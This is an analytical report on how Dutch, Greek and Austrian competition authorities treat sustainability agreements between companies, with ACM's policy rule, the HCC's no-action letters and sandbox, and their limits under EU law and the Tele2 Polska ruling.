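Van Horne objected to how ACM had used his figure. Pluimveeweb's *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip van Morgen* reports his explanation that €1.46 was the extra cost to the supermarket, which would not necessarily pass all of it on, and that ACM should have spread it over several products instead of assigning it all to fillet. The benefit of 82 cents is 56 per cent of the cost, so shoppers would have gained on fillet if supermarkets had passed on only half. They would still have paid for any cost moved to legs and wings, but nobody had asked them what better welfare was worth on those cuts.

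In the Dutch economics magazine ESB, the economist Eric van Damme considered the plan modest, since each chicken would still have less space than a sheet of A4 paper. But he found the calculation inconsistent, because ACM had counted the gain for the environment and what consumers would pay, and had left out the benefits of higher animal welfare itself. Willingness to pay measures how much shoppers care about the chicken, so under the fair-share condition a chicken's suffering counts for nothing if no shopper cares.

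The Wolters Kluwer commentary criticised ACM's treatment of the first-mover problem. Supermarkets may well compete on quality when they sell organic chicken, but most chicken is of the cheapest kind, where they compete fiercely on price. A supermarket that was the only one to replace its cheapest chicken could still lose many customers. The commentary also pointed out that the test favours causes that shoppers have heard of. Dutch consumers know quite a lot about chicken farming, but an equally worthwhile agreement on a little-known problem would fail the test.

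In 2020 ACM found that nearly all the chicken on sale in Dutch supermarkets came from birds kept in better conditions than the Chicken of Tomorrow had planned. The sector had reached the standard by its own deadline without the agreement. This supports ACM's position and weakens the claim that only a joint ban on ordinary chicken could have improved the birds' lives. It does not rule out a first-mover problem, because the publicity around the failed agreement may have pushed supermarkets to act.

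### The draft guidelines of 2020 and 2021

ACM published draft guidelines on 9 July 2020 and received 27 responses, according to its *Accompanying memo to the second draft version of the Guidelines on Sustainability*. The second draft, *Guidelines Sustainability agreements*, followed in January 2021. It defined sustainability broadly, to include working conditions, animal welfare and human rights as well as the environment, and explained how ACM would apply the Dutch and EU cartel bans.

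ACM first listed five kinds of agreement that usually do not restrict competition:

1. Joint targets that bind no individual company, such as a sector's ambition to cut emissions.
2. Codes of conduct and labels with transparent and fair rules for taking part, as long as companies can still use other labels and sell products outside the code.
3. Agreements to improve quality by dropping less sustainable products, if price and choice hardly change.
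4. Joint projects to create a new product or market that no participant could create alone.
5. Agreements to make sure that the companies, their suppliers and their distributors respect national or international standards in countries outside Europe, for instance on child labour or illegal logging.

In the draft's example of the last kind, ACM assesses each part of an agreement separately. Wood processors with 90 per cent of the Dutch market agree to buy only from approved regions and to follow the producing countries' own laws. They may keep a joint list of approved regions, pay 1.5 per cent of their turnover into a fund for checking compliance, and use a common label. They may not publish their suppliers' names, because rivals would learn sensitive information, but they may give them to a central organisation that checks compliance. They also may not agree on a fixed surcharge to cover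 their costs, since each company can decide that for itself.

For agreements that do restrict competition, ACM introduced a class called environmental-damage agreements. These reduce environmental harm that a product's price does not reflect, such as air pollution, greenhouse gases and wasted raw materials. Under the draft, companies in such an agreement did not have to compensate buyers in full if the agreement also helped, efficiently, to meet a concrete policy goal or an international or national standard that did not bind the companies themselves. A government target to cut carbon dioxide emissions by a given percentage by a given year would count as a concrete policy goal.

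ACM gave two reasons why this could be fair to the buyers. Their demand for the product creates the problem that society has to solve, and they enjoy the same benefits as everyone else. The first reason extends the polluter-pays principle from the manufacturer to the customer. In the case of the stoves, people who heat their homes with wood cause the soot in their neighbours' lungs and cannot reasonably expect the neighbours to pay for the filter. Austria's legislator used only the second reason.

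This class excluded agreements on working conditions or animal welfare, as well as environmental agreements that went further than the standard or policy goal. Those agreements still had to compensate their buyers in full. If an agreement had both environmental and other benefits, companies counted the environmental benefit for everyone and the other benefits only for buyers. Oddly, companies lost the special treatment if they were more ambitious than the government. Regulating for Globalization's *ACM Guidelines on Competition Law and Sustainability* (2020) noted a similar limit in the first draft and raised the question of whether the courts and the European Commission would accept the new approach.

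Neither of the two agreements that ACM had rejected would clearly have passed under this draft. The Chicken of Tomorrow was mainly about animal welfare, for which shoppers were still entitled to full compensation. The coal closures were about environmental damage, but counting benefits for the whole of society would not have helped because ACM had already done so. Emissions trading would still have cancelled out the reduction in carbon dioxide.

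ACM's own example avoids this problem. Five producers of a semi-finished product, who are outside the emissions trading system, agree to make production carbon-neutral within five years. The price rises by 7 per cent. ACM values the avoided emissions at the price implied by the national climate target and finds that they outweigh the cost. But only 30 per cent of the Dutch population buys the end product, and those people benefit by less than the price rise. A strict reading of the fair-share condition would rule out an exemption, and ACM wanted its special treatment to cover this situation.

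ACM accepted an assessment in words instead of such calculations if the companies had a combined market share of up to 30 per cent, or if the benefits were obviously larger than the harm. With a share that size, the remaining competition would force the companies to offer something of value. In one example, three waste companies with a 30 per cent share collect business waste together in one city and drive 20 per cent fewer kilometres. In another, soft-drink companies and packaging makers agree to use recycled cardboard. The price rise is small and temporary, and no packaging maker would change its process alone because it would fear losing customers.

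The draft also reduced the risk for companies that got the law wrong. ACM promised not to fine companies that had discussed an agreement with it well in advance, if it had seen no major concerns at the time and the agreement later turned out to be illegal. The same promise applied to companies that had published their agreement and followed the guidelines in good faith. In both cases, they had to change the agreement quickly if ACM asked. The promise was valuable because the law was so uncertain, but it protected companies only from ACM's fines.

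Meanwhile, the Dutch cabinet had submitted a Bill on Room for Sustainability Initiatives in 2019, and ACM expected companies to be able to use this statutory route too once the law was in force.

### The policy rule of 4 October 2023

On 4 October 2023, ACM replaced the drafts with a policy rule, "ACM's oversight of sustainability agreements", instead of adopting them as final guidelines. According to *Sustainability and Competition*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's competition blog, ACM toned down its ambitions for environmental-damage agreements because the Commission could not be persuaded to be more lenient in its own Guidelines, published that summer. The subtitle of *Going Dutch on sustainability*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, describes the change as a way to avoid conflicting with the Commission's guidance.

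In *Businesses can collaborate in order to achieve sustainability goals*, ACM's chairman Martijn Snoep explained that ACM follows the Commission because many collaborations can affect trade between member states, in which case EU law applies. Austria dealt with the same problem by limiting its clause to agreements without that effect. ACM chose to keep its policy useful for national agreements, but could then no longer offer its own interpretation of who counts as a consumer.

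The change of name from guidelines to policy rule matters because guidelines explain how ACM interprets the law, while a policy rule, which Dutch administrative law empowers it to issue, explains how it will use its own powers, such as the power to impose fines. In 2021 ACM believed that an environmental-damage agreement could satisfy the exemption conditions even if its buyers were not fully compensated. Since 2023 it has no longer claimed that such an agreement is lawful, but it has said that it will not act against one, which has most of the same practical effect.

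ACM follows the Commission's Guidelines for everything else. In two additional situations, it will not take enforcement action if all the conditions are met.

**Binding sustainability rules.** Companies may agree to comply with a national or European sustainability rule if:

- the rule is binding
- it is not, or cannot be, fully implemented or enforced

Agreements to comply with existing law usually fail the indispensability condition because the law already requires what they promise. That reasoning assumes that the law is enforced. If many companies ignore a legal duty and nobody stops them, the ones that obey it have higher costs, and an agreement may be the only way to get everyone to comply. ACM mentions waste recycling as an area where this may happen.

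**Environmental goals.** Companies may agree to achieve an environmental goal, such as a reduction in carbon dioxide emissions, if:

- the agreement achieves the goal efficiently
- consumers receive an appreciable and objective part of the benefits

These are the environmental-damage agreements described in the drafts. According to Conventus Law, a legal news service, ACM accepts them even if consumers are not fully compensated for their effects. The two authorities still differ, because the Commission would require full compensation. The word "appreciable" suggests that the buyers' share must be large enough to notice, and "objective" suggests that companies cannot simply assert it.

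It is not clear how much buyers must benefit for the benefit to count as appreciable. In the stove example, the buyers as a group receive 5 per cent of the value of the cleaner air, or about 11 per cent of all the benefits if the wood they save is included. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this is appreciable. For greenhouse gases, the buyers' share is far smaller. Since ACM's example is a cut in carbon dioxide, it presumably does not require buyers to receive a large fraction of the benefit. It may look instead at the amount they receive, or at other benefits, such as lower energy bills.

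ACM will not fine companies that meet the conditions in either situation. The policy rule also explains how companies can ask for informal guidance, what information they have to submit, and when else ACM will refrain from fining them. Snoep said the conditions were meant to prevent greenwashing and make sure society as a whole benefits. Lexgo's *Preventing environmental damage through sustainable cooperation*, a legal commentary that also covers the British authority's guidance, concludes that the policy rule closes the gap with the Commission's Guidelines. It adds that authorities may still judge the fair share differently, and that companies may face enforcement that varies across Europe.

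### The agreements ACM has reviewed

ACM began giving opinions on specific plans while its guidelines were still drafts. A list on the web page of ACM's *Second draft version* includes three from 2022. In February ACM announced that energy grid operators could collaborate on their plan to reduce CO2 emissions by using a shared CO2 price. In June it published what it called a no-action letter for an agreement between Shell and TotalEnergies on storing CO2 in the North Sea. That year it also approved of an agreement between soft-drink suppliers to stop using plastic handles, which are a small part of the product and of its price.

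The soft-drink agreement closely resembles the packaging example in the 2021 draft. The other two agreements are more striking, because the companies are large and the special class was meant for benefits such as lower carbon dioxide emissions. However, the grid operators use the agreed price in their own planning and do not charge it to customers. Storing carbon dioxide under the sea is a new service, and the draft already treated joint projects to create a new market as normally harmless if no participant could manage alone. Companies can therefore make a good case for both agreements without asking buyers to accept a loss.

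Since the policy rule appeared, ACM has listed twelve more initiatives on its page about the rule.

| Date | Initiative | Outcome in ACM's headline |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Waste collectors encouraging recycling | Positive |
| April 2024 | Sustainability initiative of Thuiswinkel, the online retailers' association | Fits with competition rules |
| July 2024 | Recycling of coffee capsules | Rules offer room |
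| August 2024 | Banks working together on sustainability reports | Allowed |
| December 2024 | Collaboration between asphalt producers | None given |
| February 2025 | Garden retail sector | None given |
| February 2025 | TruStone Initiative in the natural stone sector | Helps make the production chain more sustainable |
| November 2025 | Businesses in the metals sector | Can collaborate |
| January 2026 | Deposit system for brick manufacturers' pallets | Allowed |
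| June 2026 | Thrift stores in the circular textile chain | Can collaborate |
| July 2026 | Maritime sector building cleaner vessels | Allowed |
| July 2026 | Clothing sector's study of the cost of returns | Can collaborate |

Ten of the twelve headlines are favourable and none is about a refusal, whereas ACM's best-known opinions in 2013 and 2014 were both negative. The new policy alone cannot explain so large a difference, because the agreements have also changed. In the earlier cases, power companies wanted to close a tenth of the country's capacity and supermarkets wanted to remove the cheapest chicken from sale. Judging by their subjects, most of the recent initiatives involve recycling, reporting, research or shared systems for reusing things. Brick makers can use a pallet deposit and still set their own prices, and companies can jointly study the cost of returned clothes without committing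 to a particular returns policy.

The two opinions of February 2025 concern areas where ACM could have faced harder questions. The TruStone Initiative covers the natural stone production chain, and its closest parallel in the draft guidelines is the wood processors' agreement. Under that example, companies may set up a joint system for checking suppliers, but they may not share sensitive information or fix a surcharge. ACM published an impact assessment for the garden sector initiative, which suggests that someone had to work out its effects and could not simply assume it was too small or too obviously harmless to matter.

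The waste collectors' initiative is the most likely to have needed the special policy. ACM published its letter on the same day as the policy rule, and it uses waste recycling as its example of a binding rule that the state does not fully enforce. The headlines do not show exactly how many agreements needed one of the two special situations. None of the headlines mentions less than full compensation for buyers, which was the most controversial part of the policy.

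Commentators had reached a similar view by the time the policy rule came out. Conventus Law called the cases that ACM had assessed under its drafts "not very spectacular or ground-breaking" from a competition law perspective. The Wolters Kluwer post on the policy rule observed that most initiatives fitted within the existing legal framework, and that sceptics might conclude the sustainability policy had little practical relevance. ACM had made a similar point about the legal framework in its 2021 draft, writing that many of the initiatives submitted to it were compatible with the law, sometimes after minor adjustments.

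The sceptics' conclusion is too strong, because a company that wants to cooperate on recycling may not know that its plan is harmless until ACM confirms it. For such companies the informal opinion is more useful than the relaxed fair-share test, and ACM could have offered it without the policy rule. The list of cases is also a selected sample, because companies choose which plans to submit and have good reason to drop or change doubtful ones before asking. The record is therefore better evidence of ACM's willingness to reassure companies with modest plans than of how it would treat an agreement that imposed a real loss on buyers to benefit everyone else. No headline since 2022 concerns rivals who want to close capacity, as the power companies did.

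## Greece's no-action letters and sustainability sandbox

Greece also relies on its competition authority to reassure companies, but unlike the Netherlands it has written this power into its competition statute. Under Article 37A of Law 3959/2011, the President of the Hellenic Competition Commission (HCC) can issue a no-action letter, which states that the authority will not act against an agreement or practice. Companies with green projects can apply through the HCC's sandbox, an online platform designed for trying out such projects under its supervision. The letters can cover more than the Austrian and Dutch schemes do, including other public interests and conduct by a single dominant company. The HCC does not appear to have issued a letter yet.

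### From a discussion paper to a statute

The Hellenic Competition Commission's *Staff Discussion paper* of July 2020 suggested several ways to take sustainability into account when applying the rules on agreements and on dominant companies. A conference followed in September. In February 2021 the HCC and ACM published a technical report by three economists on how to measure what people would pay for more sustainable products, including people who do not buy them. The two authorities also led a working group on sustainability in the European Competition Network, through which the European Commission and the national authorities cooperate.

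Greece explained the HCC's thinking in a November 2021 note to the OECD. The HCC opposed treating environmental agreements better than other sustainability agreements, which Austria's clause and ACM's drafts did. It also rejected the strict reading of the fair-share condition, concluding that "consumers" are an abstract group and that those who benefit need not be the same people who pay. It based this on restrictions that competition law already accepts. For example, a manufacturer that lets only selected shops sell its brand may raise the price for every buyer, including those who don't care about the brand's image, and authorities still allow this if buyers gain overall.

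This argument shows only that some buyers' gains can offset other buyers' losses, which the Commission already accepts. Everyone still buys the product, so the example doesn't settle the disputed question of whether to count people who don't. The HCC's better argument was that today's buyers will themselves suffer from climate change later, and a test based on their current preferences leaves out both that harm and the interests of people not yet born. The HCC admitted that the buyers who care least about the environment are the hardest to compensate and may be among the poorest. It thought this acceptable under the polluter-pays principle, as long as authorities monitored who bore the costs.

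The sandbox idea came from financial regulation, where firms can test new services without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. The Hellenic Competition Commission opened its plan to public consultation on 12 July 2021. It argued that legal risk discouraged investors from financing green projects and that small firms suffered most. Greece had about 821,000 small and medium-sized enterprises, which produced more than half of the economy's added value, and many could afford cleaner production only by sharing the cost.

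The Hellenic Competition Commission (HCC) published two responses to the consultation, one from GSEVEE, the Greek confederation of professionals, craftsmen and merchants, and one from the American Bar Association's Antitrust Law Section. The Section's covering letter, *Hellenic Competition Commission’s Sustainability Sandbox Proposal* (2021), raises no objections and offers to discuss its comments. On its consultation page, the HCC thanked the respondents but did not summarise or answer their points. Its President, Ioannis Lianos, later wrote that the HCC had gone ahead "in view of the positive comments received".

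Parliament then gave the letters a legal basis by adding Article 37A through Law 4886/2022, a wider reform. The Greek legal publisher forin.gr reports that the law had cross-party support and took effect on 24 January 2022. The reform followed the EU directive on stronger national competition authorities that had prompted Austria's amendment. On 11 July 2022 the Hellenic Competition Commission (HCC) adopted the detailed rules in its *Απόφαση αριθμ. 789/2022* (2022), or Decision 789/2022. The platform opened officially on 3 October 2022, about a year after the date the HCC had planned for its first round of proposals. According to LexBlog, no other national competition authority had introduced such a tool before.

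### How wide "public interest" is

Companies may apply for a no-action letter when a matter of public interest arises, "ιδιαίτερα" (particularly) one concerning the goals of sustainable development. "Particularly" suggests that other public interests count. The Hellenic Competition Commission confirms this in Decision 789/2022, explaining that the reference to sustainable development is indicative and does not rule out letters on other grounds. Androulakakis and Patsalia (2022) read it the same way in *Hellenic Competition Commission decision setting out the criteria and conditions*.

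The decision names three sustainable development goals that the HCC intends to consider, among others: protecting the environment and limiting climate change by cutting greenhouse gases, technological innovation that serves sustainable development, and the green transition of small and medium-sized firms. It then adds the public-interest reasons that Greek and EU courts recognise, including:

- public order, public security and public health
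- the financial balance of the social security system
- the protection of consumers, recipients of services and workers
- fair trading and the fight against fraud
- animal health
- intellectual property
- the national historic and artistic heritage
- the aims of social and cultural policy

Finally, the HCC gives further examples of its own:

- the supply and proper distribution of essential goods and services, and secure supply chains, especially in a crisis
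- public health, which it lists a second time
- the aims of the EU's common agricultural policy, especially sustainable development
- sustainable regional development
- energy self-sufficiency under the national energy and climate plans
- jobs and decent working conditions, including for vulnerable groups
- social cohesion

The list includes working conditions and animal health, whereas Austria's clause leaves out social aims and animal welfare. The Greek term for public security, "δημόσια ασφάλεια", can also mean public safety, so AI developers could plausibly cite it to justify a safety agreement.

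However, a public-interest reason only allows companies to apply. To issue a letter, the President must give legal reasons why the agreement either falls outside the cartel ban or meets the exemption conditions. Suppose the stove makers in the earlier example applied. Cleaner air would easily count as a public interest, but the agreement restricts competition and leaves buyers €65 worse off, so the President would still have to explain how those buyers receive a fair share of the benefits. He could do so under the HCC's view of who counts as a consumer, but not under the Commission's. ACM's policy rule offers companies more in this respect, because ACM openly accepts some agreements that do not fully compensate their buyers.

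The HCC may have wanted the public interest to count for more than this. Its 2021 proposal described a "process of balancing" for hard cases and claimed that court rulings allowed an authority to consider an overriding public interest when deciding whether the ban applied. On that view, an agreement with a strong enough justification might fall outside the ban and need no exemption. Decision 789/2022 contains no method for this, so it is hard to predict how the President would do this balancing.

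### Conduct by a single dominant company

Austria's clause and ACM's policy rule apply only to agreements. A Greek no-action letter can also cover a single company's conduct under Article 2 of the Greek act and Article 102 TFEU, which prohibit a dominant company from abusing its position. A dominant company is, roughly, one strong enough to act without much regard for its competitors and customers.

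This is useful because a company can face legal risk even when it pursues a green project alone. For example, a dominant packaging supplier might refuse to sell to shops that do not return used packaging. The shops could complain that the supplier was abusing its dominance, and an exemption for agreements between competitors would not cover the refusal.

One of the HCC's worked examples raises a similar problem, although it concerns an agreement between two companies. In the example, the two largest makers of plastic products for caterers sell them only together with a new recycling service and give discounts to customers who use it. Half the plastic might be reused as a result. The HCC saw significant harm to competition, because customers could no longer buy the products alone. It thought a strict time limit would probably be a reasonable compromise, because the service could establish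 itself and other companies could still enter the market later.

The exemption conditions that the HCC mentions in Decision 789/2022 apply only to agreements. For conduct by a single company, the President would have to explain why it is not an abuse at all.

### How an application proceeds

One or more companies active in Greece may apply, but not on behalf of others. They must give evidence for three preconditions:

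1. There is an overriding reason of public interest.
2. There is real uncertainty, because the plan raises a new or difficult problem of competition law. The typical case is a question that neither the HCC, the Commission nor the Greek or EU courts have examined.
3. The agreement or practice is of major importance to the applicants and, more generally, to the national economy.

Applicants must also identify all the companies involved, describe the activities of those companies and their corporate groups, and appoint a representative to receive documents. They must describe the agreement or practice, its economic and strategic reasons, its intended results and its timetable. The Hellenic Competition Commission (HCC) expects detailed supporting evidence, such as studies, economic analyses and internal documents. Applicants must mark their business secrets, provide a summary without them, prove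 that the signatories have authority to act, and sign a formal declaration that the information is true and complete. If material facts change after filing, they must inform the HCC without delay. The HCC rejects applications that contain inaccurate or misleading information.

The HCC's investigating service, the Directorate-General for Competition, handles the file:

1. It registers the application and sends a receipt.
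2. Within 20 working days of receiving a complete application, it tells the companies whether it will examine the substance.
3. Within three months of that reply, it carries out a legal and economic assessment and recommends that the President accept or reject the application. It can recommend accepting only part of the plan, or accepting it on conditions.
4. Within 20 days of the recommendation, the President decides whether to issue a letter.

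A company with a complete file should therefore have an answer in about four and a half months. The Directorate-General will not examine an application that:

- lacks evidence for the three preconditions
- is incomplete, although it may allow extra time on a reasoned request
- comes from companies whose question is identical to one in a case pending before the Greek or EU courts
- raises the same question as a case already before the HCC
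- is purely hypothetical, with no indicative timetable
- has been filed on behalf of someone else
- comes from companies that miss deadlines for answering its questions

The Directorate-General works from the information in the file and does not have to investigate further. Meeting the three preconditions does not entitle a company to a letter. The Hellenic Competition Commission decides based on the legal uncertainty, the state of competition in the market, the benefit to sustainable development, whether the plan is necessary, and whether a workable alternative would restrict competition less. The last two factors resemble the indispensability condition, so companies will probably have to explain why they can't achieve the same result separately.

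Applying is risky for companies unsure whether their plan is legal. If the President refuses the application, he informs them without assessing the substance of the plan, so they may still not know whether it is illegal. If they withdraw the application, the HCC may use the evidence they submitted in later proceedings, including an investigation on its own initiative.

### What a letter contains and when it ends

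A letter contains:

- a short description of the facts
- the legal reasons why the ban does not apply or the exemption conditions are met
- the conclusion that there are no grounds for further action
- any conditions, and any facts on whose presence or absence the letter depends
- any end date
- a reservation that the letter does not bind the HCC, other competition authorities or the courts

No-action letters have no standard duration. The President can choose to answer only some of the applicants' questions or to cover aspects they did not raise. The HCC posts a non-confidential version of each letter on its website but does not publish it in the Government Gazette.

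A no-action letter comes from the President of the Hellenic Competition Commission (HCC) alone and is not a formal decision of the HCC. The companies remain responsible for judging whether their conduct is lawful. Courts and other authorities may take the letter into account but do not have to follow it, and the HCC may reassess the conduct, especially after a complaint.

The rules on withdrawal do not support the HCC's claim that a letter gives companies legal certainty for as long as the underlying facts stay the same. According to the HCC's summary of the statute, the President must withdraw a letter if important new information emerges, if the facts change, or if the letter relied on false or misleading information. Under Decision 789/2022, the new information may be legal as well as factual, including new court rulings and market developments. A company could therefore lose its letter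 because of a judgment in someone else's case, without having changed anything itself.

The decision also contains no promise about fines for the period before a withdrawal. Greek applicants go through a more formal procedure than Dutch ones but get no written protection like that in ACM's 2021 draft.

### What the sandbox adds to the letter

The HCC originally planned a supervised trial. Its 2021 proposal let companies discuss an idea informally, then make formal contact, and then submit studies for a full assessment. They would have to explain why they could not achieve the same benefit without cooperating and what harm to competition they expected. The HCC would measure the contribution to sustainable development with performance indicators and appoint "sustainability advocates" to help applicants.

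After a positive assessment, the companies could carry out the project for a limited period under supervision. The HCC could ask other market participants for their views, impose obligations and hold regular progress meetings. It compared this to its procedure for accepting commitments from companies under investigation, except that it could not lead to an infringement decision. It also compared the letter to one the Commission had issued in March 2021 for an event that brought companies together to produce Covid-19 vaccines. Companies would leave the sandbox once they had completed the project.

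Decision 789/2022 of the Hellenic Competition Commission (HCC) describes a website with information, examples, assessment criteria and a secure area for exchanging documents, where the HCC tells applicants its final decision and any conditions. The HCC recommends using the platform for sustainability applications but also accepts them by email. The decision does not provide for market tests or progress meetings. *Sandbox Sustainable Development*, the platform's explanatory page, still offers companies a period of supervised implementation where a particular competition problem requires it. According to the platform's home page, however, companies leave the sandbox before they implement the project.

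| | No-action letter | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Assurance that the HCC will not act | Place to submit, assess and, in the 2021 plan, try out a project |
| Subjects | Any public interest | Sustainable development, with environmental goals first |
| Supervision | Only through the letter's conditions and end date | Obligations and progress meetings in the 2021 plan |
| Result | A letter or a refusal | Usually a letter, or a finding that the project does not restrict competition |

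A company can get a letter outside the sandbox, and a project on public health, for example, would normally have to do so. In 2021 the HCC also considered granting formal exemptions under the Greek act after a change in the law. In Decision 789/2022 it explains that a letter is neither an exemption nor a finding that the ban does not apply.

In one of the HCC's examples, all dairies and their packaging suppliers agree to use milk and juice cartons with, for instance, 75 per cent recycled material. Packaging would cost more for a while, but it is a small part of the product's price, so the HCC was inclined to approve. It also viewed favourably three other examples, in which small firms share cleaner machines, an association sets a standard for recycled materials, and six supermarkets create a green standard under which food producers reuse 75 per cent of their waste.

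In the most difficult example, two Greek washing machine makers agree to stop producing inefficient models, so that neither can undercut the other. The HCC thought this might be acceptable, although it reduces production, and noted that both efficient and inefficient imported machines remained on sale. The makers also agree that one will sell to households and the other to businesses. The HCC called this a "vertical constraint" that might be out of proportion to the benefit. This assessment is surprisingly mild, because the two companies are competitors, and dividing customers between competitors is a standard example of a restriction by object.

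### No published letters

No letter under Article 37A appears to be publicly known. The Hellenic Competition Commission promised to post its letters online, but at the end of April 2026 its page for them, *No-action letter*, contained only Decision 789/2022. In August 2026, almost four years after the sandbox platform's launch, the platform's home page, *Sustainable Development Sandbox*, listed no projects and still had Latin placeholder text and an empty "Our clients" heading.

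The HCC's website shows no letters, which is fairly good evidence that it has issued none. This is weaker evidence about applications, because the decision requires the HCC to publish only the letters. Companies may have applied and been refused, or dropped their plans after an informal conversation, without any public record.

There is no known official explanation for this record, but the preconditions probably play a part. The HCC created the sandbox mainly for small firms, yet applicants need a plan of major importance to the national economy. A few workshops that share a machine can't easily meet that condition, and they may be too small to need a letter. Larger companies could meet it, but their lawyers will notice how little the letter binds the authority and what may happen to their documents.

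The requirement of a new or difficult legal problem also excludes many ordinary projects. Most plans that ACM has reviewed since 2023 would struggle to qualify in Greece, either because the legal question is too easy or because the project matters too little to the national economy. The Commission's Guidelines of July 2023, published nine months after the launch, may have reduced demand further by answering some questions that were still new in 2022.

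The HCC could relax these preconditions without new legislation. Article 37A lets it set the criteria for a no-action letter, which it can change by a new decision after a public consultation.

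## What the three models protect against under EU law

A company that relies on the Austrian clause, an ACM opinion or a Greek letter has the support of one member state's law or competition authority. Its agreement may still break the EU cartel ban. Competition authorities in other member states, the European Commission, national courts, and customers who paid more because of the agreement can all enforce that ban.

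### When Article 101 applies alongside national law

Under Article 3(1) of Regulation 1/2003, an authority or court that applies national competition law to an agreement must also apply Article 101 if the agreement may affect trade between member states. Galli and Santoni describe the threshold as any appreciable effect on cross-border trade, direct or indirect, actual or potential. An agreement between bus companies in one Alpine valley probably falls below it, but an agreement between manufacturers who sell the same product in several countries will not.

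Under Article 3(2), an authority may not use national competition law to prohibit such an agreement if it does not restrict competition under Article 101(1), meets the exemption conditions, or falls under a block exemption, an EU regulation that exempts a whole category of agreements. Article 3(2) does not cover national law that is more lenient than EU law, but under Article 3(1) and the primacy of EU law, a national rule cannot permit what Article 101 forbids. The court has to apply both sets of rules, and the EU rule prevails if they conflict.

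Suppose the stove makers from the earlier example sell in Austria and Germany. Under the deeming clause, an Austrian court must accept that buyers receive a fair share, because the cleaner air is worth more than the harm. But under Article 101, the same court must ask whether the buyers are worse off. Each is worse off by €65, so the agreement is unlawful despite the clause.

Under Article 3(3), the first two paragraphs do not prevent a member state from applying merger control, or national provisions that "predominantly pursue an objective different from" that of the EU competition rules. A parliament could argue that an exemption for green agreements mainly protects the environment, but this would probably not help the companies. The exception applies without prejudice to the rest of EU law, and Article 1 of the Regulation prohibits any agreement that falls under the ban and does not meet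 the exemption conditions, without the need for a decision. A national law with another purpose can therefore add duties, but it can't lift the EU ban. The limits of the exception are still disputed. Brook and Eben consider the relationship between EU competition law and national law underexplored in *Article 3 of Regulation 1/2003*, and call Article 3 "an unworkable compromise" in the subtitle.

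Companies are not liable under Article 101 for conduct that national legislation fully compels, as Galli and Santoni note. The Austrian clause and the Dutch and Greek schemes permit agreements without compelling any, so they do not give companies this protection.

### Is the Austrian clause a spearhead or born to fail?

Zelger addresses this conflict when she asks whether the clause will lead the way in Europe or fail. She points out that its compatibility with Article 101(3) is not clear-cut, because lawyers have long debated whether non-economic considerations, such as environmental ones, can count towards an exemption.

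BWB avoids the conflict by limiting the clause to purely national agreements, which EU competition law leaves to Austria. On this reading, the clause is narrow. Galli and Santoni, however, write in one passage that Austria's broader scope could include transnational agreements affecting the whole internal market. They infer this because BWB counts ecological benefits outside Austria. But a purely local agreement can reduce emissions that harm people in other countries without affecting trade between member states, and the clause can cover it. If an agreement does affect that trade, the clause can't exempt it from Article 101, wherever the benefits arise. Galli and Santoni accept the primacy of EU law a few pages later.

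The clause can be called a spearhead only if EU law moves towards it. The Commission's past guidelines give some support for such a move. According to Galli and Santoni, the 2001 guidelines accepted that environmental benefits for society could outweigh the harm to the buyers concerned. The Commission dropped the separate chapter on environmental agreements in 2010, and its 2023 Guidelines did not return to the 2001 view.

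Some support also came from Nicholas Emiliou, an Advocate General at the Court of Justice, whose opinions do not bind the judges. In his May 2025 opinion in a dispute between the sports agency RRC Sports and the football federation FIFA, he argued that non-economic benefits can count under Article 101(3) if they have tangible positive effects on the markets concerned or on closely connected ones. He also favoured a wider understanding of "consumer", which could include anyone exposed to the economic activity. Neighbours who breathe a stove's soot could then count as consumers. If the Court adopted this view, Article 101 might allow much of what Austria allows, and companies would have less need for the deeming clause. The Court had not ruled when Galli and Santoni wrote.

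For now, Zelger's alternatives describe different agreements. The clause works for local ones and fails for any agreement large enough to interest several countries.

### The home authority

The three models give a company the best protection against its own national competition authority, which is usually its first concern. But EU law limits the protection that authority can offer. Article 5 of the Regulation lists the decisions a national authority may take when it applies Article 101. It can order the companies to end an infringement, impose interim measures, accept commitments, and impose fines or other penalties. If the information it has does not show an infringement, it can decide that there are no grounds for action on its part.

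The Polish case concerned whether a national competition authority could go further and declare that a company had complied with EU law. The Polish authority had investigated Telekomunikacja Polska, a dominant telecoms company, and found no abuse of its position. It declared this under Polish law but closed the EU part of the case without a ruling. Tele2 Polska contested the decision, and two Polish courts held that the authority should have made the same declaration under EU law. The authority appealed, arguing that it had no power to do so, and the Polish Supreme Court referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

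In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 3 May 2011* (2011), known as *Tele2 Polska*, the Court of Justice agreed with the authority. It relied on the wording of Article 5, which mentions only a decision that there are no grounds for action, whereas Article 10 lets the Commission find that the EU prohibitions do not apply. The Regulation's preamble reserves such findings for exceptional cases. The Court's main concern was that a national finding of no infringement might prevent the Commission from finding one later, which would undermine the uniform application of EU law. In answer to another question from the Supreme Court, the Court of Justice held that Article 5 applies directly and overrides any national law requiring the authority to declare that there was no infringement.

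A national parliament can't create a safe harbour from Article 101 by letting its competition authority certify that agreements comply with it, because the certificate would have no basis in EU law. *Tele2 Polska* concerned the abuse of a dominant position, but its reasoning also covers Article 101, and the Court relied on the same limit on national authorities' powers two years later in a cartel case.

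The Dutch and Greek models respect the limit set by the Court, since neither authority claims to declare an agreement lawful. However, the President of the Hellenic Competition Commission (HCC) must give legal reasons for not acting, so a Greek letter comes closer than a Dutch one to such a declaration.

*The Perverse Effects of the Court's Ruling in Tele2 Polska* (2011), a post on the competition law blog Chilling Competition, criticised the Court for taking this power away from national authorities. It also pointed out that the Commission had never adopted a decision under Article 10. The only body that could formally declare an agreement compatible with Article 101 had therefore not done so in the first seven years of the new system.

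The home authority can still offer substantial protection within these limits. Galli and Santoni explain that published guidance binds the authority that issued it, because companies may legitimately expect the authority to follow its own announcements. ACM would therefore find it hard to pursue companies that met its conditions. In Austria, BWB and the courts have to apply the deeming clause to a purely national agreement whatever they think of it. The Greek letter offers the weakest protection of the three against the home authority, since it expressly does not bind the HCC.

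### Authorities in other member states

All national authorities have the powers in Article 5, so an agreement with effects in several countries can face several authorities. Article 13 allows but does not require an authority to suspend its proceedings or reject a complaint when another authority is dealing with the case, and to reject a complaint that another authority has already dealt with. It is doubtful whether an informal opinion counts as dealing with the case, because Article 13 refers to authorities that have received a complaint or are acting on their own initiative, and a company's request for advice is neither.

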